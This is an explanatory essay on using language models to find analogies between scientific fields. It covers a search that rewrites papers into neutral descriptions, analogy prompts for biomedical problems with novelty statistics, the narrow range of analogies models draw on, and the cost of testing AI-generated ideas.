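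### Rewriting papers without their vocabulary

Searching by purpose still depends on how a field describes its purposes. Engineers estimate the position of a moving aircraft with a Kalman filter, which updates a prediction after each new measurement. Specialists in drug dosing call a similar procedure Bayesian forecasting, and earth scientists call it data assimilation. *Same Problem, Different Field* (Kulikowski, 2026) proposes removing such terms before searching.

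A language model, Claude Haiku, reads each paper once and describes what it computes in about a hundred words. Its instructions forbid naming the field or any well-known method. For example, it should write "the stationary distribution of a damped random walk on a weighted graph" instead of "PageRank", Google's method for ranking web pages. The model also gives each paper seven short labels, for the type of data, the form of the problem and so on. An ordinary search program then looks for descriptions that share distinctive words.

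Kulikowski tested this on 109 papers from 18 families of methods. Of the 5,812 possible pairs of papers from different fields, 210 were "twins", meaning that both papers solve the same mathematical problem. A good search should rank the twin pairs first, and average precision measures how well it does so. At each twin pair in the ranking, the share of pairs up to that point that are twins is calculated, and the score is the average of these shares. If there were only two twin pairs, ranked first and fourth, the shares would be 1/1 and 2/4, and the score would be 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.04 here.

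| Text searched | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 0.222 |
| Rewritten descriptions | 0.513 |
| Rewritten descriptions with labels | 0.557 |

The improvement from rewriting is large, but the further gain from the labels could be due to chance. Four AI systems designed to compare scientific papers scored between 0.095 and 0.182 on the abstracts, worse than simple word matching. Three of them had learned from citations, and scientists mostly cite papers in their own field.

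Describing the computation mattered more than removing the field's vocabulary. When a smaller model rewrote the papers, descriptions that kept the field's terms scored 0.314 and descriptions without them scored 0.352, both well above the abstracts. With word matching, the difference between the two kinds of description could be chance.

To check that the descriptions follow the mathematics, Kulikowski had another model write two altered versions of each of ten papers, one with a different field but the same computation, and one with the same field but a different computation. The rewritten descriptions scored 0.72 for similarity to the original (1 means identical) when the field changed and 0.46 when the computation changed. The abstracts scored 0.50 and 0.55. The sample is small, but this is what should happen if the rewriting works.

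To test whether the search could find new twins, which is harder than finding known ones, Kulikowski added 392 other papers, to make 501, and ignored pairs in which both papers came from the original 109. Three language models then judged pairs from their abstracts, without the search's rankings. At least two of the three accepted 8 of the 30 highest-ranked pairs as papers that might use each other's solutions, and none of 30 random pairs. All 8 ranked in the top 20.

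Several of the accepted pairs are not very distant. The first joins a paper on tracking spacecraft with one on estimating an object's orientation, and aerospace engineers might well have connected the two. A more surprising pair joins cooperation in evolutionary games with changes in financial markets, but one of the three judges rejected it. The judges and the model that rewrote the papers all came from Anthropic's Claude family, so they may make the same mistakes. No human experts checked these pairs.

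### An imported method

Kulikowski also carried out four "imports", replacing one field's specialized method with another field's standard one. The most convincing involves drug dosing. Doctors who prescribe the antibiotic vancomycin need to know how quickly a patient's body removes it, which varies a lot from person to person. A program called NPAG represents this variation as a limited number of patient types, each with its own rates of absorbing and removing a drug. If type k makes up a share wₖ of all patients, the probability of the drug levels yᵢ measured in patient i is

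Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | type k)

NPAG looks for the types and shares that make all the patients' measurements, taken together, most probable. Astronomers and machine learning researchers use a standard method to solve the same problem when they separate a mixed population into groups. Suppose there are two types, fast and slow, and each starts with a share of 0.5. One patient's measurements are three times as probable for the slow type, so that patient counts as 0.75 slow. Another patient's measurements are equally probable for both types, so that patient counts as 0.5 slow. The new share for the slow type is the average of these two values, 0.625, and the method repeats the calculation until the shares settle.

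Kulikowski wrote about 60 lines of code for this method and ran it on NPAG's example, which has 139 measurements of the drug rifapentine in 20 patients. His program estimated the drug's clearance, the volume of blood from which the body removes the drug in an hour, at 3.90 liters, compared with NPAG's 4.00. The program's other three estimates were within 8 percent of NPAG's, and it used 15 patient types, compared with NPAG's 18.

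This shows that a match can be useful once someone has found it, but not that the search can find unknown matches, because Kulikowski had already traced this connection through citations and deliberately included the dosing paper in his test set. The other three imports also reproduced known connections, using artificial data or special cases.

Kulikowski acknowledges the search's limits. It skips papers that don't describe a computation, which excludes much of the humanities. It would also miss many connections, since 38 percent of the known twins in the larger collection ranked below the first 1,000 pairs. And because it only paraphrases what papers say, someone still has to work through the algebra to find out whether two methods are the same.

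### Samuel and Bellman in neutral words

Anyone can follow Kulikowski's instructions by hand. Without the vocabulary of checkers, Samuel's scoring rule might read:

> The procedure scores each situation in a sequence with a weighted formula. It then works back from the scores of the situations that could follow, taking the highest where the decision-maker chooses and the lowest where an adversary chooses. If the result differs from the earlier score, it adjusts the formula's weights to reduce the difference.

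Bellman's equation, together with the usual way of solving it, might read:

> The procedure gives each situation in a sequence a number, calculated from the numbers of the situations that could follow. It averages over chance outcomes, adds any immediate payoff, and takes the largest result where the decision-maker has a choice. It repeats this for every situation until the numbers stop changing.

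A program that matches words would rank this pair highly. In symbols, with V(x) for the number assigned to situation x and x′ for a situation that could follow, the two procedures work back like this:

Samuel: max min V(x′)

Bellman: max [R + γ × average of V(x′)]

R is the immediate payoff and γ is the discount on later payoffs. Without an adversary, chance, immediate payoffs or discounting, both expressions become max V(x′), so the two procedures give the same result.

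Otherwise Samuel's rule and Bellman's equation can recommend different choices. Suppose one option leads to a situation worth 2 or 8, and another to a situation worth 4 or 5. If an adversary decides what happens next, the first option is worth 2 and the second 4, so Samuel's rule picks the second. If a coin toss decides, the first is worth 5 on average and the second 4.5, so Bellman's equation picks the first. Samuel's program also computes its values with a formula, while Bellman's method usually stores them in a table. A successful search would therefore only have shown someone in 1960 that the two were worth comparing.

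### Why hindsight makes the search look easy

Such a search probably would not have succeeded in 1960. Anyone who writes these descriptions today knows they should match, so it is natural to call both a checkerboard position and the condition of a factory machine a "situation", and to begin both descriptions with the same sentence. A writer who didn't know they should match might have described Samuel's rule as fitting a formula to data, which is also correct, and the search would have paired it with statistics.

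A language model has the same advantage. Its training text probably includes textbooks that explain Samuel's program in Bellman's terms, so it could describe the program that way without naming anyone. Removing names from the description therefore doesn't remove the model's knowledge of which papers belong together.

The choice of test case is also biased, because someone who already knows the answer enters Samuel's paper and checks whether Bellman's comes up. A researcher in 1960 would have had thousands of papers to start from, and the search would have returned a list of possible matches for each, nearly all of them useless.

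Attempts to repeat Swanson's discovery by computer show how much the result depends on the method. When *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked possible connections to Raynaud's by the number of intermediate links, fish oil came 1,025th. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used only records from before 1986 and tried eight combinations of rules and filters, which placed fish oil between 45th and 141st. A doctor in 1985, who didn't already know the answer, could not have known which combination worked best, and even that one would have listed 44 other suggestions ahead of fish oil.

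A fairer test would search only papers published before a chosen date, using a language model trained only on text from before then. The researchers would settle the search method in advance, run it on papers chosen at random, and report how many of the top suggestions were useful and how many were worthless. A language model for a 1960 cutoff would be hard to build because there is much less text to train it on.

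Making predictions now and waiting is simpler. Swanson published his idea about fish oil before anyone had reported a trial in Raynaud's patients, so a later trial could have proved him wrong. Kulikowski's eight accepted pairs could provide a similar test if specialists in each field tried the other field's method on their own data and published the results, including the failures.

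## Can language models propose analogies that solve research problems?

Kulikowski's search can only match papers that already exist, and a researcher still has to work out what one field could take from the other. A researcher can also give a language model an unsolved problem and ask it for an analogy. The model's training text covers far more fields than any scientist could study.

*Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (Shen, Druckmann and Zou, 2026) describes a two-step procedure for finding analogies, based on Gentner's theory. In the first step, the model lists the objects in a problem and the relations between them, names a problem in another field that shares some of those relations, and writes out which objects correspond. The model is instructed to match objects by what they do, not by superficial likeness. In the second step, it uses this mapping to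 look for an established method in the other field that might solve the original problem.

### Brain signals and earthquakes

One of the resulting analogies concerns electrical signals from the brain, which researchers record with sensors outside it. The model compared this with locating earthquakes:

| Brain signals | Earthquakes |
|---|---|
| Neural source | Point where the earthquake starts |
| Brain tissue | Earth's crust and mantle |
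| Electrical signal | Seismic wave |

In both cases, according to the model, a hidden source sends out waves, the waves weaken as they cross an uneven medium, and sensors outside pick up a mixture of them. From seismology it took the double-difference method, which locates earthquakes in pairs. If t₁ and t₂ are the times that waves from two neighboring earthquakes take to reach the same station, the method adjusts the estimated locations to reduce

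(t₁ − t₂ as observed) − (t₁ − t₂ as calculated)

Suppose a seismologist's model of the crust predicts that waves from two earthquakes will take 10.0 and 10.4 seconds to reach a station, but it omits a layer of slow rock that delays both by half a second. The recorded travel times are 10.5 and 10.9 seconds, so each earthquake, located separately, seems farther away than it is. Subtracting one time from the other cancels the delay and leaves the 0.4-second difference the model predicted, so the method doesn't change the earthquakes' relative positions.

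This looks promising for the brain, because the skull and tissue also distort signals in ways that are hard to measure. But the electric field of a neural source reaches the scalp almost instantly, so there are no useful travel times to subtract. Someone adapting the method would have to compare another quantity, such as signal strength. If the skull weakens two neighboring signals to 80 percent of their original strength, their ratio stays the same. Also, earthquakes usually happen one at a time, whereas many neural sources are active together, so someone would first have to separate their signals. The model's description of both signals as traveling waves hides the lack of useful travel times, which a transfer record of the kind Yao and colleagues propose should reveal. Shen and colleagues tested four suggestions on data, but not this one.

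### Fifty biomedical problems

Shen and colleagues compared their analogy procedure with two simpler prompts. They used a language model to collect 266 papers that had solved a biomedical problem with an idea from outside biomedicine, chose 50 of them, and had a model restate each paper's problem without hints about the solution. Three language models then proposed solutions using the analogy procedure and each of the simpler prompts. One prompt asked only for a solution. The other asked the model to name another field with relevant methods and then search that field, without drawing an analogy.

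For each suggestion, a separate program retrieved up to ten related papers, and a language model used them to judge whether anyone had already applied the method to that biomedical problem. Each percentage in the table is out of 250 suggestions.

| Share of suggestions judged novel | Plain prompt | Another field, no analogy | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 22% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 27% | 59% |
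| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 38% | 69% |

The analogy procedure also produced more varied suggestions. Shen and colleagues collected 150 suggestions per problem for each approach and measured their variety, counting similar answers as partly the same. The plain prompt gave the equivalent of about 6 different solutions, the second approach 8, and the analogy procedure 16.

Four biomedical AI researchers then compared 50 pairs of suggestions, one from the analogy procedure and one from the second approach, with two of them judging each pair. They found the analogy-based suggestion more novel 78 percent of the time, but they considered only 67 percent of the analogy-based suggestions reasonable, compared with 86 percent of the others. They agreed little more than they would by chance on which analogy-based suggestions were reasonable, so even specialists find it hard to tell the good ones from the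 bad by reading them.

### What the comparison does not isolate

The extra novelty may come mostly from the distance between fields rather than from the mapping. A language model scored that distance from 0 to 10, and the average was about 7.1 for the analogy procedure and about 5.7 for the second approach. A method from a more distant field is less likely to have been tried in biomedicine, whether or not the match is good. To test this explanation, one could take each field that the analogy procedure chose, search it without the mapping, and compare the results. If the suggestions were just as good, the mapping would be unnecessary.

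The choice of problems also favors distant sources. All 50 came from papers in which researchers had solved them with ideas from other fields, so a useful distant source was known to exist. A scientist with an unsolved problem doesn't know whether such a source exists, and the best answer may come from their own field.

The judgments of novelty are rough, too. When Shen and colleagues tested their yes-or-no judge on 98 research ideas that experts had rated, it agreed with their average rating 63 percent of the time, while pairs of experts agreed 57 percent of the time. The judge's errors probably don't explain a gap as large as 2 percent against 50, which appeared in all three models. A more serious limitation is that a suggestion can be novel because it is useless. When the same kind of model rated how well each analogy would help solve its problem, the analogy procedure averaged about 7.3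 out of 10, compared with 8.6 for the second approach.

### Four suggestions tried on data

Shen and colleagues also chose one promising suggestion for each of four other problems and had an AI coding program carry it out with little human help.

| Problem | Source of the analogy | Borrowed method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how individual cells respond to a drug | Economics | Finite mixture model | Error in the predicted range of responses fell from 1.65 to 0.13 |
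| Finding which signals between cells have an effect | Telecommunications | Signal-to-noise ratio | Beat 14 existing methods on one of two measures |
| Measuring how one side of the brain influences the other | Communication networks | PCMCI, a method for finding causes in time series | About as good as the existing method |
| Predicting how well short DNA-like molecules work as drugs | Chess | Piece-square tables | Matched or beat the best published results on 2 of 6 datasets |

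The chess analogy is the most distant. Many chess programs give each piece a value for every square it might stand on, using one table for the opening and another for the endgame, and blend the two as the game goes on. The effect of a building block in a short DNA-like molecule also depends on where it sits. The borrowed method gives each block one value near the ends of the molecule and another near the center, and blends them in between. With these values, a simple model did better on five of the six datasets when the data was divided one way, and on all six when it was divided another way. To match the best published results, it also needed the benchmark's own counts of short sequences.

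In the first test, the analogy from economics was that consumers vary in how they react to the same policy change, as cells vary in how they react to the same drug. A finite mixture model, like the drug-dosing program NPAG, divides such a population into types. The mixture model alone predicted the average response poorly. Combining it with an existing biological model produced the large improvement.

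These tests show that language models can suggest analogies that lead to working methods, sometimes very good ones, but not that the analogies were necessary. Medicine already had NPAG, so medical researchers didn't need economics to find this kind of model. PCMCI came largely from climate researchers, so the comparison with network traffic led to a method from a third field. Shen and colleagues did not test what the simpler prompts would suggest for the same four problems, and four selected successes don't show how often suggestions work.

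The same doubt applies to an earlier attempt in chemistry. In *LacMaterial*, Guo (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 model for analogies that might improve a solid battery electrolyte, the material that carries lithium ions between a battery's electrodes. One suggestion was to design it like a data center's backbone network, with enough overlapping routes that a single blockage matters little. The model's top candidate replaced some of the lanthanum in a known electrolyte with neodymium and some of the zirconium with hafnium. Guo found the analogy-based candidates bolder than those from a plain prompt, but checked them only by computation. Each new element is chemically similar to the one it replaces, so a chemist might well have tried both substitutions without an analogy.

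### A narrow choice of sources

A language model can draw on every field in its training text, but it tends to use only a few. Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, asked ten models for ten analogies to each of many everyday stories and metaphors. Even when told to be creative and varied, the models usually drew their ten analogies from only two or three groups of subjects. For a sentence beginning "Don't judge a person", they repeatedly used books and quiet rivers. Grok 4.5 had the widest range, averaging 3.5 groups.

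Different models also tended to choose the same subjects, so asking a second model may add little. Changing how a model picks its next word made the analogies more varied, but usually worse. In one small model, the method that gave the most variety lowered the average quality from 4.28 to 3.80 out of 5.

The biomedical experiment shows a similar pattern with research problems, rather than everyday sentences like "don't judge a person", which strongly suggests a book. When GPT-5.2 used the analogy procedure 50 times on the same problem, it named an average of only 4.5 different fields, compared with 10 for Claude and 15 for Gemini. Researchers could address this by choosing the source fields themselves, perhaps at random from a long list, and leaving only the mapping to the model.

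### Training on one science and testing on another

Proposing an analogy is easier than using it to make a discovery, because a discovery requires detailed knowledge of the target field. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on one science helps a model discover things in another. They gave a small open model a set of chemical elements and some desired properties, and asked it for the formula of a matching material. An answer counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a material added to a database after the training data ended.

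A version trained only on genomics, where the task was to propose changes to DNA sequences, found far fewer materials than a version trained on materials. Genomics did help when the model trained on both. This mixed version generally found more materials when more of its genomics examples were unlike any others in the set. At best, it slightly outperformed the version trained only on materials, but the comparison is not quite fair because the mixed version had twice as many examples.

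The experiment did not ask for analogies, and DNA changes have little in common with crystal formulas. It therefore doesn't contradict the biomedical results, where the models had already trained on a great deal of biomedical text. It suggests that knowledge of a second science adds to knowledge of the target but can't replace it, much as Uzzi and colleagues found that unusual combinations did best when added to a conventional base.

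### What research group leaders thought

In *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2026) asked 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society to rate ideas written by GPT-4. Group leaders may be the best placed to judge such ideas because they would have to spend money on them. Each idea was for a joint project between the rater and an unnamed colleague, based on both researchers' recent papers. The colleague might work at the same institute or in a distant discipline.

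The leaders rated 4,451 ideas from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting), and the average was 2.4. The most common rating was 1, given to 37 percent of the ideas, while 25 percent received a 4 or 5. For a scientist who can read ten suggestions in a few minutes, two or three interesting ones might be worth the time.

Ideas that paired the leaders with more distant colleagues tended to get lower ratings. Distant combinations may make worse ideas, or raters may prefer ideas closer to the work they already know. Gu and Krenn point out that their design can't separate these explanations. Raters from neither field could help show which is right.

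A low average is also hard to interpret without a human comparison. Gu and Krenn gave seven doctoral students the same kind of information and had them write 148 ideas, with ten minutes for each and no internet. Six group leaders in physics-related fields rated the ideas without knowing who or what had written them. The average rating was 2.47 for the students' ideas, 2.50 for GPT-4's and 2.58 for those from the newer GPT-5.2, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Scientists don't usually develop ideas in ten minutes, so the comparison gives little evidence of what an experienced researcher could do in a month. The ratings also measure how interesting the ideas are, not whether they are correct.

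### The cost of testing

Shen, Druckmann and Zou estimate that the analogy procedure costs about two cents per problem, whereas the trial of Swanson's idea about fish oil took 32 patients and at least six weeks. When ideas are this cheap to generate, the difficulty is in testing them.

Uzunoglu and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a model can't just produce the true ideas. Suppose that of the plausible but untested claims a model makes, a share γ is true on average. The ratio of discoveries to errors is then

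γ/(1 − γ)

If γ is 0.1, the model makes nine false claims for every true one, and asking for more claims doesn't change the ratio. A more cautious model could raise γ by staying close to what people already know, but its discoveries would be less surprising. When Uzunoglu and colleagues changed the training data so that their model made more discoveries about materials, it also made more errors.

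How much this matters depends on how hard it is to check results. Mathematicians can often check a result easily, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) credits programs such as Lean, which verify formal proofs, with removing a critical bottleneck. Some results are easy to check even without such a program. The Jacobian conjecture of 1939 concerns functions that use polynomials to move points to new positions. According to the conjecture, if a determinant measuring how the function stretches space is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial function can move every point back. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge published a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Claude Fable 5. To check a counterexample like this, a reader only has to calculate the determinant and find two points that the function sends to the same place.

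Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spend on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for ways to verify what AI produces. These are the scientists' own impressions, and 15 of the 18 researchers behind the survey are affiliated with Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI, though reporting a growing backlog does not obviously help them sell it. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a *Scientific American* report on the survey, notes that AI is helping less in the laboratory.

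*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests two remedies. Automated laboratories could run some experiments on request, and human experts could discard weak proposals before anyone tests them. Expert screening may be difficult for distant analogies, since the four biomedical researchers hardly agreed on which ones were reasonable.

### Fewer topics or more

If many scientists take suggestions from the same few models, they may end up working on the same things. Scientists already ask for such suggestions. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring new directions often asked it what to investigate, but those working on a specific question usually brought their own idea and asked ChatGPT to improve or assess it.

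Research that uses AI seems to cover fewer topics. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, examined 41.3 million papers and used a language model to identify those that relied on AI. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't and receive nearly five times as many citations. But AI use reduces the range of topics studied by 4.6 percent and engagement between scientists by 22 percent.

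Ambitious scientists may adopt AI sooner, so the tools don't necessarily cause the difference in output between scientists who use AI and those who don't. The narrowing of research topics is also weak evidence about analogies from language models. According to Physics World, the papers date from 1980 to 2025, and for most of that period scientists used AI to analyze data, not to suggest ideas. Those methods work best where data are plentiful, which alone may explain why they draw people toward established topics.

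AI can also have the opposite effect when it supplies missing information. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compares proteins whose structure was unknown before AlphaFold with those whose structure was already known. Basic research on the first group grew by 15 to 40 percent relative to the second, so scientists moved toward proteins they had neglected. The study has found no such shift so far in the early stages of drug development.
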